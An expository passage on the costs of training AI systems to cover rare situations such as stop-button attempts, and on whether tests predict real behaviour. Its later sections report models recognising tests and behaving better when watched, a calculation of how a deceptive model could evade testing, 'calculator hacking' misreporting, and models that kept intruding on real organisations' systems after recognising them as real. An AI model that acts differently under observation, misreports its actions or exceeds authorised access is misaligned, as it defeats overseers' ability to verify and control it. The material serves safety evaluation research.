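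The experimenters would also need to vary how long the agent operates after people start to object. tailcalled's account predicts that agents that stop at once will stay reliable, while those that must keep following instructions will gradually become less so. Soares's account predicts that both kinds will become less reliable as they become more capable. He expected weak systems to miss the change, so small agents that failed to detect it wouldn't refute him, and the experiment would have to cover a wide range of capability. It should include language models already trained on a great deal of text about how people react to being frightened, because a network that learns about people only from altered episodes has much less basis for detecting anything unusual in them.

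## What covering unlikely situations costs in ordinary use

Training on altered situations may make an AI worse at its ordinary work, even if the behaviour it learns carries over to real situations. For example, an AI that spends half its training on people reaching for a stop button may do its ordinary work less well than one trained only on ordinary days. Researchers have measured such losses in image classifiers, language models and simulated robots, with results ranging from no loss to near-complete failure at the ordinary task.

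### Giving rare cases more weight

The simplest way to cover a rare situation better is to count it more heavily. Suppose a designer has records drawn from a distribution p but wants the average score under another distribution q, such as the weights of a coverage objective. *Importance weighting* multiplies each recorded score f(s) by the ratio of the two probabilities:

average of f(s) under q = average of [q(s) / p(s)]·f(s) under p

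Byrd and Lipton (2018) explain in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weighting each situation by q(s) / p(s) works because p(s) cancels. A situation that occurs with probability p(s) contributes p(s)·[q(s) / p(s)]·f(s), which is q(s)·f(s).

Suppose someone reaches for the button on 10 of 1,000 recorded days, and the designer wants those rare days to make up half the total weight. Each rare day is then weighted by a ratio of 50, and each ordinary day by about 0.505. An AI that scores an average of 0.9 on ordinary days and 0.2 on rare ones has a plain average of 0.893 and a reweighted average of 0.55.

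The records have to contain every situation that the objective scores. If nobody in the records shouts from the next room, p(s) is 0 for that situation, so there is no score to multiply and the coverage coefficient is infinite.

Even when every kind of situation appears, large weights make the average noisier. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an average with the same amount of noise, if all scores vary equally:

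n_eff = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

If the 10 rare days share half the weight, each has a weight of 0.05, while each of the 990 ordinary days has about 0.0005. The weights add up to 1 and their squares add up to about 0.025, so the effective sample size of the 1,000 days is about 1/0.025, or 40 equally weighted days.

| Combined weight of the 10 rare days | Ordinary days that one rare day counts for | Effective sample size |
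|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 11 | 550 |
| 25% | 33 | 147 |
| 50% | 99 | 40 |

The designer still has 990 records of ordinary days, so they can estimate the AI's performance on those days as accurately as before. The noise comes from the rare days, but it affects ordinary use because the same policy handles both. If one of the ten rare records contains a mistake, that record counts as much in training as 99 ordinary ones. A policy with limited flexibility may then get some ordinary days wrong in order to fit the mistake.

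Constructing more rare cases works better than weighting a few of them heavily. Adding 133 rare days would raise the effective sample size from 40 to about 500 when rare days carry half the total weight. But the constructed days have to resemble real ones, and this is difficult to achieve with imagined wishes.

### Networks that fit all their training data

Weights matter most when a model can't get everything right. Byrd and Lipton give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. The line has to miss some points, and the weights determine which ones. A large neural network can often fit every training case. Its error on each case is then zero, so the weighted total is zero whatever the weights are.

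Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights had a large effect on how often the networks answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the photographs, this effect had almost disappeared. After a majority vote over nine runs to reduce random variation, an average of 82 percent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test photograph. Among networks with the same class weights but different random starting points, 78 percent agreed.

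The effect of the weights also faded in BERT, a language model, when it was trained to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, however, the effect took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. Engineers usually stop after three or four, so the weights may still affect the model when training ends.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave a formal account of this fading. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to methods that change the weights during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is the ordinary practice of minimizing average training error.

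Their simplest proof is about a linear model with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, than training cases. With squared error, each training step changes the parameters θ by

−η·(q₁·e₁·x₁ + q₂·e₂·x₂ + … + qₙ·eₙ·xₙ)

where η is the step size, and qᵢ, eᵢ and xᵢ are the weight, current error and input of case i. Every step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so the model can only reach points that differ from its starting point by such a sum. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one of these points fits all the cases. The weights change the route and the speed, but any training that brings every error to zero ends at that point.

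Zhai and colleagues compared three training methods on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, importance weighting and a method that concentrates on the worst group all ended with the same parameters. They prove similar results for very wide networks trained for a long time, provided that the weight on each training example settles at a value above zero. They accept that real networks may behave differently from these idealised ones.

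When a network can fit every training case, doubling or halving the weight of recorded cases doesn't harm performance in ordinary use, but it doesn't protect against errors in rare situations either. For the weights to have an effect, the designer has to keep the network from fitting everything. One way is *L2 regularization*, which adds a penalty on the squares of the parameters. Another is early stopping, which ends training before the fit is complete.

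Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization restored some of the effect of the weights, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They were unhappy with L2 regularization as a remedy because the strength of the penalty then controls how much the weights matter. A designer who wants rare days to count for half has no rule for choosing that strength. Zhai and colleagues also prove that a weak penalty is not enough. If training error can still fall below ε, the predictions of a very wide network differ from those of ordinary training by at most roughly √ε. The penalty therefore has to make the network noticeably worse on its training data before the weights have much influence.

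Changing the training data works better than reweighting it. When Byrd and Lipton removed photographs of one class instead of giving them less weight, the networks' answers did change. Zhai and colleagues also recommend adding training cases or starting from a better model. Both are reasons to construct new rare situations rather than reweight old ones.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) still describes the effect of weighting as fading over long training, with only partial remedies. However, the theory doesn't apply to a model that lacks the capacity to fit its data. The data mix mattered a great deal for the small language models trained on invented biographies.

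### The price of protecting the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), tries to minimize the error on whichever of several known groups the network handles worst. It gives each group a weight, increases the weights of groups with high error, and uses the weights to update the network. Unlike fixed importance weights, these change as the network improves.

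They used three sets of data in which an easy shortcut works for most cases:

- In Waterbirds, a network has to distinguish water birds from land birds. Most water birds appear against water, but 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land.
- In CelebA, it has to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of 162,770 training photographs show blond men.
- In MultiNLI, it has to decide how one sentence relates to another. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but in 1,521 of 206,175 training examples a sentence with such a word follows from the other sentence.

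The table gives accuracy on test cases, in percent. The average reflects the training mix, so it mostly measures ordinary cases.

| Data and training | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, full fit | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
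| CelebA, full fit | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, full fit | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When the networks fitted all their training data, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. Waterbirds is the clearest case here of extra protection without lower average accuracy, since group DRO raised accuracy on its worst group by 17 points.

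The strong penalty made group DRO much more effective, but under ordinary training it reduced accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 60.0 to 21.3 percent. When a network can't fit every case, its average loss is lowest if it fits the common cases and gets the rare ones wrong.

With the strong penalty, group DRO also had slightly higher average accuracy in Waterbirds than ordinary training did. But a designer who cared only about ordinary pictures wouldn't use such a strong penalty, and could get 97.3 percent without it. For a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues searched for good settings for each method separately. Group DRO then lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points in Waterbirds, 2.0 in CelebA and 1.4 in MultiNLI, and raised accuracy on the worst group by 27.7, 41.1 and 11.3 points, respectively.

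Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often the rare group appears in use. Suppose that a share x of cases come from the group that ordinary training handles worst in Waterbirds, and that the rest resemble the training mix. Group DRO makes fewer mistakes overall once

27.7·x > 3.5·(1 − x)

which is true when x is above about 11 percent. If a mistake on the rare group does ten times as much harm, the threshold drops to about 1.2 percent. For a fault like ignoring an attempt to press the stop button, it would be lower still.

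Fixed weights gave a worse trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group in MultiNLI equally often, average accuracy fell from 82.8 to 81.2 percent and worst-group accuracy fell from 66.4 to 64.8 percent. The network apparently learned the rare group's training examples very well at the expense of the other groups. Sagawa and colleagues also construct an example in which no fixed weights lead to the best worst-case solution. That solution has a worst error of 0.6, but whatever the weights, the weighted average error is lowest for a solution that does extremely well in one of two situations and has an error of 1.0 in the other.

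Part of the loss in average accuracy comes from the shortage of rare examples. In Waterbirds with the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test pictures in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to the error of a group with n examples, where C is a constant they tuned, so that training gave small groups more weight. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, while the average fell from 96.6 to 93.7. Recognising water birds on land does not inherently make water birds on water harder to recognise, so more pictures of the rare kind would probably have given the same protection with a smaller drop in average accuracy.

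These gains also depend on knowing the groups in advance. Zhai and colleagues cite two broader comparisons on realistic tasks, where such methods mostly did no better than ordinary training, even with early stopping.

### Protection against changes in the input

A designer who can't list the groups can instead ask for good performance under every distribution close to the recorded one. Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe a version that lets the inputs move by a limited distance. For a linear prediction with coefficients β, the worst possible squared error has an exact formula:

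worst-case error = (√MSE(β) + √δ·‖β‖)²

MSE(β) is the ordinary average squared error, δ limits the average squared distance the inputs can move, and ‖β‖ is the size of the coefficients. Large coefficients are risky because they magnify any movement in the inputs.

Covering unlikely situations can make a model less accurate in ordinary use. Suppose there is one input with an average square of 1, the best slope for ordinary use is 2, and unpredictable noise adds an error of 1. If δ is 0.36, the slope that minimizes the worst-case error is 1.25 rather than 2.

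| Slope | Ordinary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.84 |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 4.00 |

Reducing the worst-case error by 17 percent raises the ordinary error by 56 percent. More data wouldn't change this. The model has to use the same slope whether or not something has moved the input, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases.

Wang and colleagues think the standard method is often too conservative because it guards equally against movement in every direction. They use outside knowledge to treat some movements as less plausible. In the example, a designer who knew that the input would never move could go back to a slope of 2 with no loss in ordinary use. The improvement comes from covering fewer situations, so it is safe only if the outside knowledge is right.

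Some drawbacks of covering unlikely situations don't appear in an ordinary score. Korkmaz, in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares agents trained in the ordinary way to play the video game RoadRunner with agents trained using RADIAL, a robust training method that discourages an agent from changing its action when somebody slightly alters the image. Both kinds of agent estimate the value of every available action and take the one with the highest estimate.

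Korkmaz sometimes made the agents take the action they ranked second. This did little harm to the ordinary agent but greatly reduced the robust agent's score. Forcing them to take the action they ranked last hurt the ordinary agent more. The ordinary agent had therefore ranked its second-best and worst actions more accurately, even though neither agent would normally take those actions. The robust agent also overestimated the value of its best action. Korkmaz reports similar problems with two other robust training methods.

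A proof shows how training can favour such errors. Robust training adds a penalty that shrinks as the best action's lead over its closest rival grows. For example, if three actions have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0.45, and the agent estimates them at 1.1, 0.45 and 0.495, the lead grows from 0.5 to 0.605. The smaller penalty can outweigh the loss of accuracy, in which case the wrong estimates score better in training than the true values. The agent still chooses the best action, but it ranks the other two in the wrong order.

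Poor estimates for an AI's second choices do no harm until its first choice is unavailable, perhaps because an operator has forbidden it. An AI that has to change its plans on request needs good second choices, so Korkmaz's finding is relevant to coverage objectives. But slightly altered images are a narrow kind of unlikely situation. Training on imagined wishes would reward the AI for taking different actions when people want different things, which might improve its estimates for those actions. The results don't settle whether it would.

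### How minimax regret training can stall

The largest losses in ordinary performance occur when a search for high regret concentrates on situations where the policy can't improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with T-shaped mazes. The agent has to turn left or right towards a goal it can't see, and scores 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. It can do no better than guess, for an average of 0, while a policy that always turned the correct way would score 1, so the agent's regret stays at 1. In an ordinary maze the best score is 0.9, so even an agent that never finds the goal has a regret of only 0.9.

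A search for the highest regret will keep selecting T-shaped mazes, although the agent has nothing more to learn there. The agent will then get little practice in ordinary mazes, where it could still improve. The resulting policy still satisfies the minimax regret objective, which depends only on the largest regret.

Beukman and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game with 64 levers, where the correct lever scores 1 and any other scores −1. Sometimes the agent can see which lever is correct, and sometimes the game hides the answer and multiplies the scores by 10. An agent that guesses when the answer is hidden has a regret of about 19.7, while one that always pulls a wrong lever when the answer is visible has a regret of only 2.

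PLR⊥ is a training method that replays high-regret situations. An agent trained with it, using exact regret, spent almost all of its training on situations where the answer was hidden. It guessed correctly about one time in 64 in those situations, which is the best possible result, but it failed when the answer was visible.

Their remedy adds further rounds of training:

1. Train the policy to minimize its largest regret, and record which situations the search selects.
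2. Fix the policy's behaviour after every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in those situations.
3. Search the remaining situations for high regret, and change only the behaviour that is still free.
4. Repeat until the search has covered every situation.

Fixing the earlier behaviour preserves the guarantee on the largest regret. Each new round can lower the largest regret among the remaining situations but can't raise it. However, if a remaining situation begins the same way as an earlier one, the fixed behaviour may rule out the best response to it.

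A program based on this idea, ReMiDi, guessed as well as PLR⊥ when the answer was hidden and always chose correctly when it was visible. Beukman and colleagues also tested it on simulated robots. In some training situations, a robot had to walk despite disturbances. In others, it had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. They then measured how well the robots walked without disturbances. The Ant robot scored −50 after training with PLR⊥ and 257 with ReMiDi, and the Walker robot scored 126 with PLR⊥ and 344 with ReMiDi.

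Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to make training stall, and they note that stalling has not been a major problem in many earlier tests. In a simple test where the policy could recognise every situation, ordinary minimax regret training reduced regret to zero in all of them. An agent can also learn something useful when training concentrates on the wrong situations. In another experiment, PLR⊥ trained an agent almost exclusively in mazes where it was blindfolded, and the agent still solved many test mazes.

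They add that current programs estimate regret imperfectly, which makes stalling less of a problem. Better estimates could therefore make stalling worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got their most reliable mice from exact regret, but only in mazes where the mouse could see everything relevant. An AI that can't tell whether a voice on the telephone belongs to its owner or to a thief has a large regret that it can't reduce. A search that estimated this regret accurately might fill the AI's training with telephone calls and leave little time for its ordinary work.

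### When to expect a cost

If training an AI to cover rare situations has made it worse at its ordinary work, a designer can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If a larger network restores the lost performance, the old one lacked the capacity for both tasks. If more examples of the rare situations restore it, the network was probably learning accidental features of the few examples it had. If neither helps, the most likely explanation is that the AI has to act before it can tell an ordinary situation from a rare one. In that case, only a better source of information or a smaller set of situations to cover will reduce the loss.

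This last cause explains why, in the stop button example, the "Watchful" policy scores 10 points less than "Busy" on ordinary days. Until Watchful checks whether anyone wants it to stop, it can't tell a day when somebody is reaching for the button from any other day. A bell on the button would recover those 10 points where a larger network wouldn't, because the AI could then work at full speed until the bell rang.

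Training an AI to stop on request should reduce its ordinary performance very little if the signal is clear, the network is capable and the designer constructs plenty of examples. Training it to follow broader instructions is likely to reduce performance more, because the designer needs examples of far more situations unless the AI learns a rule that covers many of them at once. People also express most of their wishes through hints and half-finished remarks, so the AI will often have to either interrupt its work to ask what they mean or act on a guess.

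## Whether tests in constructed situations predict behaviour in real use

Before anyone relies on an AI trained to stop on request, its designer wants to know whether it will stop. Months of real use may pass without anyone trying to stop it, so the designer has to construct such attempts and test the AI on them. Researchers disagree about how much a good result in such tests can establish.

### Drawing requirements at random

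Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua give the most exact answer in *Alignment via Generalization*. Their "proxies", each with a loss ℓ, a distribution D of examples and a threshold τ, stand for the separate requirements that people have of a system, and a distribution T gives the probability of drawing each one. In *Aligned-PAC learning*, the aim is to find a policy h that minimizes

P[ average of ℓ(h, x) over examples x from D is greater than τ ], for (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T

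This is the chance that the policy fails a randomly drawn requirement.

The main example is a car that learns to drive by predicting what human drivers do. On a wide road, people drift slightly to the left or right, and the car incurs a small loss whenever it predicts this drift imperfectly. Most of its driving is like this. Hazards are so rare that a 50% chance of hitting each one would add almost nothing to the car's average loss.

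Suppose a hazard appears in one moment out of 100,000. Car A has a loss of 0.100 on ordinary roads and 0.50 at hazards, while car B has a loss of 0.101 on ordinary roads and 0.01 at hazards. The average loss is about 0.100 for A and 0.101 for B, so A looks better, although its loss at hazards is 50 times B's.

Now suppose one requirement allows a loss of up to 0.15 on ordinary roads and another allows up to 0.05 at hazards. Both cars meet the requirement for ordinary roads, but only B meets the one for hazards. A gains nothing by predicting ordinary driving better, because it already meets that requirement. If the hazard requirement has a probability of 0.1 under T, A fails a tenth of the time, however rare hazards are on the road. Another requirement can be to stop fully at stop signs, even though many human drivers roll through them.

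The probabilities in T are weights that the designer chooses, like those of a coverage objective. The thresholds prevent a good score in common situations from making up for a bad one in rare situations.

### What 70,000 examples can establish

Let r be a policy's true average loss on a requirement. If r is above the threshold τ, the policy's violation is (r − τ)², and otherwise it is 0. R(h; T) is the average violation over requirements drawn from T, and R(h; T_tr) is the average over the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the *misalignment gap* as

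G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_tr)

A large positive gap means that the policy does worse on new requirements than its success in training suggests. A small gap is reassuring only if the policy also did well in training, because a policy that fails old and new requirements equally badly has a gap of 0.

To estimate the gap, a tester draws N new requirements from T and makes N random picks from the training requirements, with repeats allowed. The tester then tries the policy on k fresh examples of each, works out the average violation in both groups and subtracts. If all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ when

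N = 8·ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

For an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, ln(4/0.05) is about 4.38, so N is 3,506 and k is 10. The test therefore needs 3,506 new requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples in all.

In each group, the allowed error includes up to 0.025 for chance differences between the sampled requirements and another 0.025 for having only ten examples per requirement. Drawing more requirements would reduce only the chance differences. Suppose a policy fails exactly half the time on a requirement that allows failure half the time. Its true violation is 0, but in ten examples it will sometimes fail six or more times, and the measured violation averages 1/80. Violations can't be negative, so these errors don't cancel out.

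The *multilevel estimator* deals with this with less testing. The tester first measures many requirements with one example each, which takes little work but gives a biased estimate. The tester then estimates how much the result would change with two examples per requirement, then four, eight and so on, and adds these corrections to the first estimate. Each correction is the violation calculated from all of a requirement's examples minus the average of the violations calculated from each half of them. The corrections quickly become smaller and vary less, so the tester needs fewer requirements at the levels that use many examples.

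Halving the error then takes about four times as many examples instead of eight, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. With the constants in their proof, however, the multilevel estimator would use about 4 million examples for an error of 0.1, and it needs fewer examples than the simple method only when the error is below about 0.0015. A tuned version would probably need far fewer examples.

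An error of 0.1 is also large enough to miss substantial violations, because the violations are squared. A policy that exceeds every new threshold by 0.3 has an average squared violation of 0.09. If it met all its training requirements, the true gap is 0.09, but the estimate could be 0. With an error of 0.01 the test would detect this gap, but the simple method would then need about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples.

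A pass-or-fail test is more practical. The tester draws 600 requirements, tries 35 examples of each, and accepts the policy only if its average loss on every requirement is within that requirement's threshold. A policy whose true loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 1 percent of T has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The test takes only 21,000 examples, but a good policy can fail by chance if its true loss is close to any of the 600 thresholds.

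These guarantees apply only to requirements drawn from T. Suppose T includes a requirement to stop when someone shouts from the next room, and each draw has a one in 1,000 chance of selecting it. A test with 600 requirements has a 55 percent chance of leaving it out, so a policy that never stops for shouting could easily pass. If the designer didn't think of shouting, the requirement wouldn't be in T, and no test drawn from T would include it.

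Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing T is an open problem. They suggest that an AI could propose requirements, but it might have the same blind spots as the system under test. They also leave open their central question of how many training requirements are enough. The guarantee holds only for a policy fixed in advance, so a designer who uses the results to improve the policy or choose between policies needs new test data or a more careful analysis.

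The mathematics also assumes that the test examples come from the same distribution as the cases the requirement covers. A staged attempt to stop an AI differs from a real one at least in being a test. Soares expected a capable AI to notice when designers had altered people's wishes in training, and an AI might notice a test in the same way.

### How often models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. In a September 2025 study of training against covert misbehaviour, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a sharp rise in evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), trace where it came from by studying part of the training of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The share of alignment tests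 in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

This stage of training rewarded capability, came before any safety training, and included no alignment tests. The model never made such remarks in capability tests, so it had not simply learned to mention tests everywhere.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured *metagaming*, reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent between the end of this stage and the released model. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. They can't yet tell whether the model now has better reasons for behaving well or has merely stopped writing about oversight.

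Counting written remarks can therefore miss much of a model's awareness that it is being tested. The alternative is to ask models directly, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. They measured success by the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

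The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. The comparison doesn't include later models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, so it may understate what current models can do.

Small differences between these scores mean little. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11 percent of the variation in ratings of real transcripts. Using the same questions for every model could also lower a score by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues corrected for both problems but had to assume that the models answered honestly.

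A deceptive model with a score of 0.89 could still make many mistakes. If it misbehaved whenever it thought a case was real, and mistook 20 percent of tests for real cases, 100 tests would expose it about 20 times. It would be much harder to catch if it misbehaved only when it was more certain. If only one test in 1,000 made it certain enough, it would have a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 tests without misbehaving.

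### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points to experiments in which recognising a test and changing behaviour because of it varied partly independently of each other. To find out whether recognising a test changes behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the scenario the same.

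Hobbhahn describes two experiments in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work. A model took covert actions more often when researchers deleted remarks about being in a test from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. Both results suggest that models behave better when they think somebody is testing them, so tests make them look safer than they are.

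Both changes had smaller effects than they would if awareness were the only influence. Hobbhahn suggests that models may have several motives at once, or that deleting a remark doesn't remove the awareness behind it. An inserted remark might also work partly as a reminder to follow the rules. The experiments are therefore good evidence that awareness matters, but they don't show how far behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in real use.

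Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that were associated with fake or suspicious content. According to Hobbhahn, the model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, although he thinks some questions about cause and effect remain.

Models don't reliably believe an instruction that says they are talking to real users. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given such an instruction still assigned a probability of 15 to 55 percent to being in a test. Without it, the probability was about the same or higher. A study that uses this instruction to create its "real" condition is therefore comparing two levels of suspicion, and may underestimate how much behaviour differs between tests and real use.

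Making the scenario more accurate doesn't always help either. Hobbhahn recalls a model that did not believe OpenAI would make a system called o4 or o5, because it expected the next one to be GPT-5. His team had to rewrite the test to fit the model's false beliefs. He also worries that any attempt to reduce evaluation awareness might only make it harder to detect.

### Tests made from real conversations

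A tester can avoid inventing scenarios by starting from real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
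4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, make the same measurements on real conversations with the new model and compare.

This method gives each kind of situation the weight it has in real use, as judging a random sample of real cases does, but it works before anyone uses the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

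Models rarely took these simulated conversations for tests. Williams and colleagues applied three measures of awareness to GPT-5.2, with separate copies of the same model as judges:

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A judge calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
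| The model reasons about scoring or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

On every measure, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. The judges mostly recognised traditional tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across several releases, when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. Where they could compare it with OpenAI's tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and those tests were right 54 percent of the time.

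Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, and this cruder forecast was more accurate for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation is most useful when behaviour changes from one model to the next, but a designer can't know beforehand that it will.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

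To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue real conversations between users and GPT-5.4 itself. The large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation's technical setup and the real one. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

The recorded users in the simulation had been reacting to the old model, so testing the new model on their messages might have given misleading results. This made relatively little difference for ordinary chats with two similar models. It could matter much more if the new model provoked people, because the recorded messages would not change in response.

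AI agents that use tools are harder to simulate. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, since it might cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, then asked a judge which of two sessions, one real and one simulated, was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulating model could consult the original session, the relevant code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

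Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside auditor could use such forecasts to spot large problems, but not small differences between models.

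Rare failures remain the main weakness of simulations based on old conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million has about a 10 percent chance of including it. They suggest sampling dangerous-looking conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but the old conversations may contain nothing that would lead to the failure. For example, if nobody in the records tried to stop the AI, the simulation can't test whether it would obey.

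### When the situation itself reveals the test

When a situation is missing from the records, testers have to construct the task, even if everything around it is realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works when they tested whether models employed as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. They rebuilt Petri, a tool in which one model plays the users and surroundings of another, to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

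They compared three sets of sessions: real work their own staff had done with Claude Code, the same kinds of task in the simulated surroundings, and simulated tasks that offered an opportunity for sabotage. When models were shown a real session and a simulated one with an ordinary task, most did worse than chance at picking out the test, and the best was right only 62 percent of the time. But all the models they compared judged the sabotage tasks more test-like than real work, so the task, more than the surroundings, made a session look like a test.

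In 36.3 percent of cases where it reasoned before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned without prompting that it might be in a test. A preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they warn that a model might attempt sabotage only when it was very confident it would not be caught.

They also argue that some suspicion does no harm, because if a task made models equally suspicious in tests and in real use, their behaviour in tests would still be representative. This is a sound point, but it requires the real task to exist, since nobody can check how suspicious a model would be in a real situation that has never occurred.

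Testing for a coverage objective makes this problem worse, because the tester deliberately concentrates on rare situations. Suppose that one in 1,000 of an AI's sessions is a test, that somebody tries to stop it in half of the tests, and that this happens in only one in 10,000 real sessions. Even if every test is a perfect imitation, an AI that knows these rates should conclude from an attempt to stop it that it is in a test with a probability of

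0.001 × 0.5 / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.83

The tester can hide attempts to stop the AI among ordinary tasks. If only 1 percent of the tests include an attempt, the probability falls to about 9 percent. But the tester then has to run 99 ordinary tests for every useful one, and would need many more for anything rarer.

### Mistaking a real situation for a test

A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of its models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the internet available. Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

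All three models began by treating the real systems as part of the exercise, and they responded differently when evidence to the contrary appeared:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for its connections, and it thought that a date in 2026 proved the setting was staged. Both were genuine.
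- An internal research model assumed for most of its run that the systems were simulated. It later concluded that its target was real and stopped.

The research model was the newest of the three. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but cautions that these were isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison, and that it would need more tests to be confident.

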